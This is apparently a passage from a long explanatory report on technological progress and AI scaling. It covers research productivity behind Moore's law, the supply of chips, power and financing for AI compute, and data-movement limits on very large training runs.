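Research productivity is the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. For Moore's law, the study defines it as:

research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip / effective number of researchers

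Bloom and colleagues use a constant growth rate of 35% a year. Compounded continuously, that rate doubles the transistor count every two years, which is a 41% rise from one year to the next.

Nobody knows how many people worked on Moore's law, so the study estimates the number from research spending. It adds up what the main chip companies and their equipment suppliers spent on research each year, then divides the total by what a highly skilled worker earned that year. The blog Nintil, which reworked the data, gives that wage as $48,450 in 1995 and $92,898 in 2015. A research budget of $100 million therefore counts as about 2,060 researchers in 1995 but only 1,080 in 2015. These are "effective" researchers, because the money may have been spent on laboratory equipment instead.

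Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is 7% a year, or a doubling about every ten years. Transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell as fast as effort rose. *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, puts the decline at 6.8% a year.

### A formula for rising difficulty

Economists who follow Jones describe this kind of progress with a law of motion, a formula for how fast a technology improves given its present level and the research going into it:

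growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(-β)

A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip, and S is research effort.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If researchers often solve the same problems separately, λ is lower. At 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the growth rate.

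The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find, as in Romer's model. If β is 1, every doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce.

Growth stays constant only if the rise in S^λ cancels the fall in A^(-β), which gives:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

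The ratio λ/β is how many times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. For Moore's law, it is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.2. Over ten years the number of transistors doubles five times, to 32 times the original number. Since 32^0.2 is 2, the original number of researchers would now produce half the original growth rate. To maintain that rate, the industry has to double the number of researchers every ten years.

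The record determines only the ratio, so values of 0.5 and 0.1 would fit as well as 1 and 0.2. The difference matters if research effort suddenly jumps. Doubling the number of researchers overnight would double the growth rate if λ is 1, but raise it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. In both cases the extra growth would fade as chips improved, unless effort kept growing faster than before.

A ratio of 5 is high compared with that of the wider economy. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. US productivity rises by perhaps one or two percent a year, so each doubling of effort comes with an improvement of roughly 15 to 30%. In chips, each doubling came with a 32-fold improvement. Research productivity fell at a similar pace in both cases, so we can infer very little from the rate of decline alone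 about how fast a technology is advancing.

### More expensive factories and fewer firms

Research budgets do not include the cost of building factories, which rose much faster. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb that *The real cost of sequencing* cites when comparing genetics with the chip industry, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, or 19% a year before adjusting for inflation. A leading-edge factory can cost $20 billion today, so at this rate one would have cost about $5 million in the early 1970s.

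Transistor counts doubled twice as often as factory costs did. If a new factory processed as many wafers as the old one, with chips of the same size, the factory's construction cost per transistor halved every four years. Transistors could therefore keep getting cheaper for customers even as factories became more expensive.

The difficulty fell on individual companies, each of which had to sell enough chips to pay for its next factory. If total sales grow by 9% a year and the cost of a factory grows by 19%, the number of leading-edge factories the industry can afford halves about every eight years. The number of companies at the leading edge fell faster, from more than twenty around 2001 to three in 2018, halving roughly every six years.

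Consolidation probably made research more efficient. When twenty companies each develop their own version of the same process, they repeat much of one another's work, and three companies repeat less. Each remaining company can also spread the cost of its research and factories over a larger share of the world's sales. But with only three companies left, mergers and exits can't keep freeing up money for each new generation as they did for earlier ones.

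### Whether a percentage is the right measure

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) argues that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, which implies that research productivity fell 18-fold. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher was about 64,000 times more productive in 2014 than in 1971, because chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster with 18 times as many researchers.

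Both assumptions fit the same transistor counts. The critics also say the study is inconsistent. It measures medical progress in years of life gained, because life expectancy rises roughly in a straight line, but it measures crop yields in percentages, although they also rise in a straight line.

Bloom and colleagues accept part of this. In their paper, they call their unit a convenient definition and suggest that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. In a reply published with the critics' essay, they say that ideas have no natural unit and that they chose exponential growth because it underlies rising living standards. They argue that where progress is linear despite growing research, exponential growth is even harder to achieve.

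The reply works for Moore's law, but making it means giving up the broad claim in the paper's title. Moore's law is about doublings, so the effort needed per doubling determines whether it can continue. Counting individual transistors would make almost any late generation look like a great success, because doubling a chip with a billion transistors adds another billion. Guzey and colleagues concede that the unit of an idea does not matter if the question is whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth.

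They also point out that a study of one product can't show whether ideas are getting harder to find in general. An economist writing a century earlier might have studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, and would have missed the transistor. Bloom has said that individual fields obviously slow down and that the question is whether enough new ones appear. The 18-fold figure therefore describes how hard it was to improve one technology, and a successor to the transistor could start with quite different values of λ and β.

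### Whether spending measures the effort

Guzey and colleagues also doubt the count of researchers. In an exercise they call hypothetical, they eliminate the 18-fold rise in three steps.

- Counting only research on semiconductors, and leaving out the other work of companies such as IBM, lowers the factor from 18 to 8. Bloom and colleagues report this estimate themselves.
- If half of the remaining research concerned other devices, such as solar cells and sensors, the factor falls to 4.
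- If the most gifted engineers moved to software, and the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, each might produce a quarter as many ideas. The factor then falls to 1.

If large, ageing companies also made it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, then ideas would have become easier to find.

Only the first step is based on the study's data. The assumption about talent comes from research on mathematically gifted young people. In that research, those in the top quarter of a percent were about six times as likely to get a patent as those near the bottom of the top one percent. Most of them never worked on chips, so the comparison is a poor guide to the people chip companies hire. The point about ageing companies would explain the extra effort but does not reduce it, because a slow company that needs twice as many researchers still has to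 pay them all.

Even the critics find it implausible that the number of researchers stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues also question whether worldwide research effort, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005.

A more serious weakness is that the study uses wages to adjust for talent. It assumes that less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to its total for research effort. Guzey and colleagues argue that pay varies much less than ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who was about to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard, while the average man with a four-year degree earned $20,516. If average talent fell, the study overstates the growth in effort, though nobody has measured by how much.

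Nintil asks whether Intel distorts the result, since it spent far more on research than any other company in the data. Counting Intel alone makes the fall in productivity much steeper, which is unsurprising because Intel was only three years old in 1971 and its research grew from almost nothing. Between 1996 and 2015 Intel multiplied its research spending by 6.7 and AMD by only 2.4, yet AMD then improved its processors faster. Perhaps Intel had become worse at research while ideas were no harder to find, but AMD was also catching up from behind and relied on TSMC to manufacture its chips.

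Nintil recalculates the research effort using only TSMC and the equipment makers, to separate making transistors from designing processors. Their research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after dividing by wages. Dividing by consumer prices gives a similar figure. Nintil concludes that no plausible choice of firms yields constant research productivity.

| Research counted | Period | Rise in effort | Effort doubled every | Density doublings per doubling of effort |
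|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, all research | 1971–2014 | 18 times | 10 years | 5 |
| Bloom and colleagues, semiconductors only | 1971–2014 | 8 times | 14 years | 7 |
| Nintil, TSMC and equipment makers | 1995–2015 | 8 times | 7 years | 3 |

The last column assumes that density doubled every two years throughout. Nintil treats its own 8-fold rise as a match for the study's lower estimate, but Nintil's rise took less than half as long, which implies that effort grew about twice as fast. Nintil's figure probably overstates the growth for the whole industry, because TSMC was a young company taking a growing share of the world's chipmaking. Effort still rises substantially in every version. The ratio λ/β could be anywhere from about 3 to 7.

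### Research or production experience

Another explanation of the trend gives research a smaller role. In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built so far doubled. Economists call this Wright's law, or the experience curve, and usually explain it as learning by doing. If it also holds for chips, the industry may have advanced more because it made so many of them than because its research budgets grew.

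Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on 62 technologies, including transistors and memory chips, with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted several formulas to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted later costs. Wright's law predicted best, but close behind was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year regardless of how much is produced.

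Moore's law and Wright's law did nearly equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If a product's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years, then cost falls by 20% every two years, just as it would if it depended only on time. In general, if cost falls exponentially at a rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, the exponent in Wright's law is m/g. Devendra Sahal pointed out this relation in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that it held closely across their data.

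Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that Moore's law and Wright's law have identical expected forecast errors when production grows at a perfectly steady rate. Wright's law can clearly outperform Moore's only if production growth varies a lot, which it rarely does. Causation may also run from lower costs to higher production, because a cheaper product sells more. And experience may lower costs through research, because companies that sell more expect larger future sales, which gives them a reason to spend more on improving the product.

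Research effort on chips grew fairly steadily for decades, as did production and transistor counts, so their growth alone doesn't show which one drove the others. Research effort rose 18-fold while Moore's law held, but a smaller effort might also have been enough to sustain it.

The history of chip manufacturing is strong evidence that research played a large role, though. Engineers worked on extreme ultraviolet light for more than thirty years before factories used it in volume, and experience with older light sources would not have produced a mirror that reflects it. Production experience mattered more after a new process reached the factory, where engineers learned to get more working chips from each wafer. Sales of those chips then paid for the next round of research. Even an explanation based on production therefore has to include large and growing spending on research.

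### If the research force had stopped growing

The law of motion roughly shows what would have happened if the industry had kept its research force at its 1971 size. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the doubling time starts at two years and lengthens by about seven weeks every year, reaching 3.4 years in 1981 and eight years in 2014. Chips in 2014 would have had about 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971, whereas real chips had more than a million times as many. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the increase would have been about 10,000-fold. Progress would have continued in both cases, but Moore's law would have failed within the first decade.

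Research productivity fell for more than forty years, but Moore's law didn't slow because research effort grew by 7% a year, which offset the decline. Nintil argues that this shouldn't be surprising. Successful companies and economies also grow exponentially, so their research budgets can too, and steady progress from growing inputs may be normal. However, research effort can't outgrow the supply of skilled people forever. If productivity kept falling at the same rate, another 43 years of Moore's law would require 18 times the research force of 2014.

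Increases in research effort have also begun to yield less progress. Transistor density on a typical TSMC chip has risen by only about 8% a year since 2020, even though chipmakers have kept raising their research budgets. If λ and β had kept their old values, density would still have risen by 35% a year with research effort growing at 7% a year.

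## Supplying the computing power: chips, memory, electricity and money

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. The largest training run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 800 times as many as Chinchilla's. Developers achieved this growth by using more and better chips and training for longer.

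### How much of the growth is bought

Most of the growth in computing power comes from using more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. The cost of acquiring them doubled every 13 months, according to Epoch AI. Performance therefore grew 2.5-fold a year while cost grew 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance each year as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, spending supplied about 70% of the growth and better hardware about 30%. The estimates by Genewein and colleagues imply the same split.

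The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The record for electrical power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Larger sites account for about 70% of the growth in computing power, and chips that do more work per watt account for the rest.

Longer training runs add a little computing power. Runs for notable models have lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010, but this can't go on for much longer. A developer who starts a very long run is stuck with the methods and chips of the day it began, so Epoch thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, but each such switch can be made only once.

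More powerful supercomputers multiply training compute by 2.5 each year, and longer runs multiply it by 1.2. Together they account for a threefold yearly increase, less than the fivefold growth in training compute. The gap may arise partly because the figures cover different machines and periods, and developers may also have given single runs a larger share of their chips.

Under Moore's law, a chip buyer got twice as many transistors every two years for about the same price, while chipmakers bore the rising costs of research and factories. The trend did not depend on customers doubling their spending every year. AI developers, by contrast, get most of each increase in computing power by buying more chips, so if their budgets stopped growing, most of the growth in AI compute would stop at once.

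### The forecast that money would run out

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown elevenfold a year. The 2019 essay *On AI and Compute* summarises replies by Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Carey pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than that, so the trend came mostly from larger budgets. The essay estimated that even companies as big as Google and Amazon could keep it up for only about two and a half more years. Garfinkel agreed that the pace was unsustainable and added that progress looked less impressive if it had needed so much compute.

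As predicted, the early doubling time of 3.5 months did not last. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used about 10²³ FLOP by the essay's figures. At the early pace, the largest training runs of mid-2025 would have needed about 10³¹ FLOP. Grok 4, released that summer, used a twenty-thousandth of that. Compute grew about threefold a year between the two systems.

But the critics were wrong about what would happen next, because AI products began to earn revenue and outside investors paid for much of the expansion. The essay had assumed that money for AI would have to come out of a company's other research, which managers would resist. It had also assumed that after the limit, developers would have to wait for hardware to get cheaper before they could run larger projects, with costs halving roughly every four years. On the essay's trend, a single project would have cost about $700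 million by the end of 2019. Frontier runs cost about $500 million in early 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, who expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

One reader replied to the essay in 2019 that the chip industry would build more factories if AI developers were willing to pay for enormous numbers of processors. This is roughly what happened, although the industry can't expand every part of the supply chain at the same speed.

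### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip begins as part of a silicon wafer, usually at TSMC. A second factory then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's parameters and deliver them quickly. Each stage has its own capacity, and the stage with the least capacity limits the number of finished chips.

Wafers were not scarce in 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that two million of Nvidia's H100 processors would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity at the 5 nm node. Nvidia could therefore expand by taking wafers from other customers, much as Apple had taken about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2023. This growth ends when AI chips fill the leading-edge factories. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by only 8% a year between 2014 and 2023, and a new factory takes three to five years to build.

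Packaging was in shorter supply. TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips, CoWoS, places the processor and its memory side by side on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and planned to reach about 35,000 a month by the end of 2024, then grow by 60% annually through 2026. A packaging plant needs complicated machines from many suppliers and specially trained staff, so money alone doesn't speed up expansion much.

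High-bandwidth memory was just as scarce. Moving data now takes more energy than computing with it, according to *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), and a processor with too little memory bandwidth spends much of its time waiting. In 2024 manufacturers had already sold nearly all their output up to 2026. They were expanding production two- to threefold that year, but largely by converting lines that had made ordinary memory, which left buyers of ordinary memory short. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main producers, announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers such as data centres.

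Chip output has still grown quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, 65% more than in the quarter before. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the computing power it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

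Demand has grown even faster. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing power used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% within four months in early 2026. Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because the company did not have enough servers, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

### Electricity and construction

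Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its chips have the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Before the AI boom, even the industrial plants that used the most electricity, such as aluminium smelters, rarely needed more than a gigawatt.

Such a site can take less than two years to build. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch ranked as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, had no working chips in early September 2025. Six weeks later it had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s, and by April 2026 it had twice as many.

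Epoch's 2024 study found that gas and solar plants took under two years to build, but new power plants in the United States waited about five years on average for permission to connect to the grid. A new transmission line took about ten years, and a large transformer could take two. Paying for electricity was much less of a problem than these delays. Epoch estimated that building and running gas plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to about 40% by 2030.

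Developers therefore look for ways to avoid the queue. Some generate electricity on site or buy it directly from a neighbouring power station. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities objected that the deal would let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs, and tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts. Anthropic obtained capacity from five projects, most led by different developers. Each project already had a large power connection or was further along in getting one, so builders could work at all five sites at once.

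### Epoch's 2024 forecast

In the study, Epoch asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each possible constraint, it estimated how much supply would exist by then and how much of it one company could use. It then converted the supply into FLOP, assuming a training run of two to nine months.

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
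|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from several US regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch expected electricity to become the limiting factor first, then chips.

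Epoch's power calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

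To find out whether one company could get that much power, Epoch projected that American data centres would have 30 GW of capacity for AI in 2030. It assumed that the largest company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share for the training run, which comes to about 8 GW.

This forecast dates from 2024, and parts of it already look too cautious. Epoch calculated that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 for one company to have enough. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total of a year earlier. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. The forecast looks cautious partly because Epoch expected chip production to grow by only 30 to 100% a year. However, Epoch was counting chips of a fixed size, while the newer figure also includes improvements in each chip.

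Power capacity is also ahead of the forecast, at least in companies' plans. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 GW in 2027, which is about what Epoch thought the largest company would have in 2030. New Carlisle, one of the biggest sites, is already at the lower end of Epoch's range for one campus. Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at its Hyperion site by the start of 2028, about five times the record of May 2026.

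Training runs are harder to check because developers have disclosed little about their newest ones. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 would require training compute to grow about threefold a year, which is slower than the recent trend.

Epoch AI's assumption that a company with 10 GW could give 8 GW to its largest run looks more doubtful. Epoch also estimates that training, experiments and inference each take about a third of the electricity that AI uses. If that split continued, the largest run could get about 3 GW. A company can postpone other work during an important run, but not if paying customers are already short of capacity.

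Newer assessments reach a conclusion similar to the original study's. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW of power, and they do not expect energy to stop compute from growing before then. They are less clear about how much it will have grown by 2030, giving a factor of 125 in one passage and 3,000 in another, which correspond to about three and five years of fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from September 2025, again found that growth could continue through the decade. It listed a change in investors' mood, tighter regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

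### Who pays

Global spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. In June 2026, Epoch projected that by the third quarter Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together spend more on construction and equipment than their operations brought in. A company in that position has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to continue.

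AI developers are even less able to pay in advance. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind this expansion. About $34.5 billion went to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the lease payments going to repay the lenders.

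Most lenders did not want to depend on Anthropic alone. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt with this guarantee, but wanted 8.5% on the part without it, which would also be repaid last. Google provides similar backing for another $15.2 billion of debt for data centres.

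Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But The Information, reporting on a panel discussion it held, calls capital the main bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. The panelists were executives from three smaller cloud companies, which may find it harder to borrow than a leading developer backed by Google and Broadcom.

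Anthropic's loans show that investors will finance a developer well before it has the revenue, but only if a stronger company shares the risk. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost about $700 billion, and guaranteeing most of that would be a very large commitment even for the suppliers.

### After 2028

OpenAI and Anthropic could expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. At the end of 2025, they together used about 15 to 20% of the computing power in operation. OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch calculates that if two companies with a combined 20% share kept growing at these rates relative to the world total, they would use about 80% of it within five years. If the world total grew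 only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would reach that share in about three years, near the end of 2028. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the whole industry.

The industry would then have to grow fourfold a year to keep frontier compute on its present path. Epoch estimates that this would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with chips improving. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output.

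Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* examines what happens if spending stops growing. He expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an advance like the one since ChatGPT, which took about six years, would take 20 to 25. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months. If only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in performance per dollar remains, it doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law. Nesov adds that natural text will run out at about the same time. The philosopher Toby Ord also expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

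Growth would slow gradually, because chips stay in use for years. Suppose the amount of computing power bought each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and spending then stays level while chips improve by 30% a year. If companies kept their old chips running, the total stock would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

It could also become worse than Nesov's figures suggest. Better hardware comes from research, and Moore's law continued only because chipmakers kept doing more of it. Sales of AI chips now fund a growing part of that research, so if they levelled off, hardware might improve more slowly. Chen and colleagues set a goal of making AI a thousand times more efficient within ten years, which would require efficiency to double every year. They count on better models for part of this gain and do not present the goal as a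 forecast.

The main reply to the slowdown argument is that revenue is growing fast enough to pay for further expansion. Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Compute spending has also been growing, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

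Revenue is not all profit, though, because each new customer uses computing power that the developer has to buy. Todd doubts that Anthropic can keep growing at its early-2026 rate, because there aren't enough chips to serve the extra demand.

Revenue growth can delay the slowdown, but revenue eventually faces the same limit as spending. The two companies' revenue came to about $72 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If it quadrupled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in mid-2028 and $16 trillion, about a seventh of today's world output, in mid-2030. Growth on that scale would require AI to take over a large part of the existing economy or make the whole economy grow much faster.

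## Running one training job across many thousands of chips

In pretraining, all the chips in a cluster work on the same model, and every chip must finish its share of one step before any of them can start the next. A single slow connection can therefore hold up the whole cluster. A larger cluster also has more data to move and more parts that can fail, so ten times as many chips may not train a model ten times as fast.

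### One training step

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024. The model's 405 billion parameters are far too many for one chip, so Meta split the work in three ways at once. It ran 128 copies of the model, each processing a different part of the batch, the text used in one training step (here about 16 million tokens). It divided each copy's 126 layers among 16 groups of chips. Within each layer, it cut the matrices into eight slices, one per chip. Together, these splits used all 16,384 chips (128 × 16 × 8).

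In each step, every copy runs its tokens forwards through the layers and predicts the next token at each position. It then works backwards from its errors to find the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. The 128 copies average their gradients and make the same update, so they stay identical. One step took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which takes roughly six seconds at the speed Meta reported.

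Mixture-of-experts models allow a fourth split. In these models, parts of each layer exist in many versions, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Developers can put different experts on different chips.

| Method | What developers split | What the chips exchange | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients for every parameter, once per step | 128 copies |
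| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Each token's intermediate results, between one group of layers and the next | 16 groups |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices in a layer | Partial results, in every layer | 8 slices |
| Expert parallelism | The experts | Each token's intermediate results, on the way to its expert | Not used |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how much data each method sends between chips. With data parallelism, each copy of the model receives about two numbers per parameter per step, however many copies there are. For Llama that is 810 billion numbers per copy, or about 6 billion for each of the copy's 128 chips. Tensor parallelism requires far more communication, because the chips have to combine partial results in every layer, on both the forward and backward passes. Developers usually confine it to chips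 in the same server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism needs little traffic but leaves chips idle. At the start of a step, the last group of layers has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it. Developers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into pieces and sending them through one after another:

idle share = (groups − 1) / (groups − 1 + pieces)

With 16 groups and 64 pieces, chips are idle 19% of the time. A newer schedule removes this idle time entirely by postponing some of the backward calculations to fill it, but it requires at least 31 pieces for 16 groups. The drawback of smaller pieces is that each chip has to load the same parameters again for every piece.

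Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that goes into useful operations. Meta reported utilisation of between 38% and 43%. If utilisation holds steady, doubling the number of chips doubles the speed of training.

### How large a batch can usefully be

A developer can finish training sooner by running more copies of the model, each processing as much text per step as before. Each step takes about as long but uses a larger batch of text, which gives a more accurate gradient, so the run needs fewer steps. Beyond a certain batch size, called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate enough that adding text barely improves the step.

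A 2018 analysis by Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gives an approximate rule:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Tokens, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5 | 1.25 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Four times | 1.25 | 5 |

Suppose a developer starts at a quarter of the critical batch size and uses four times as many chips. The run goes 2.5 times as fast but needs 60% more tokens. Quadrupling the chips again makes the run only 1.6 times as fast and multiplies the tokens by 2.5.

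The critical batch size grows as models improve. Almost any text shows how to change a bad model, but as the model gets better, its errors become small enough to show up only across many examples. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this growth in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* and used it to train a one-billion-parameter model, starting with small batches and enlarging them along the way. The model reached a slightly lower loss than the original run, with 43% fewer steps. Meta had done something similar with Llama, raising the batch from 4 million to 16 million tokens.

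What matters for future runs is how fast the critical size grows with scale. *How to Allocate Your Tokens* (2026) cites evidence that it grows mainly with the number of training tokens and depends little on the size of the model. A fit that *Power Lines* (2025) quotes, from experiments on a model with 302 million parameters, is:

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used this fit to set batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, with a 20% safety margin. But the critical batch size is not a sharp threshold. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the fit puts it at about 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model for a run of that length and found that the loss at a batch size of 2 million tokens was within 0.004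 of the loss at smaller sizes.

For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, the fit gives a batch size of about 36 million tokens, so Meta could probably have doubled its batch without much waste. But the efficient batch size grows more slowly than the number of training tokens, so larger runs need more steps. If parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, a run with 100 times the compute has a model ten times larger and needs about 3.4 times as many steps. To finish in the same three months, the run has to complete each step in less than a third of the time.

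### Limits from moving data

An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, so it has to use each number many times to stay busy. When a chip multiplies two square matrices, doubling their width multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, so small matrices are more likely to leave the chip idle while it waits for data. To avoid this with 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs matrices about 900 wide. Links between servers are much slower than memory, so the pieces that servers work on have to be larger still, but every extra chip makes those pieces smaller.

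Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the smallest piece of work that keeps a chip busy and counted how many such pieces fit into one step. This gives the largest cluster that can run efficiently, and hence the compute available in a given time. They then used the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to find the model that needs exactly that much compute. For a model without experts, the result is:

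largest efficient run ∝ (batch size / layers × training time × chip speed / smallest piece)²

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the limit as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For servers with eight H100s each, a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months of training, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the same formulas, a run of that size would train a model with about 13 trillion parameters on roughly 2.5 million H100s. A fuller simulation gave the same limit.

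Larger runs remain possible but become expensive. By one estimate, utilisation in these runs falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. At those rates, using ten times the compute in the same time takes 22 to 32 times as many chips.

Delays set a harder limit, because a matrix multiplication and the exchange that follows it take at least about 9 microseconds, however many chips share the work. In the simplified model, each layer needs two of these in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so one training step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run therefore has time for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the run covers 8.8 quadrillion tokens, enough for 440 trillion parameters under the Chinchilla ratio. Training at that scale takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding chips cannot take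 a three-month run past this "latency wall".

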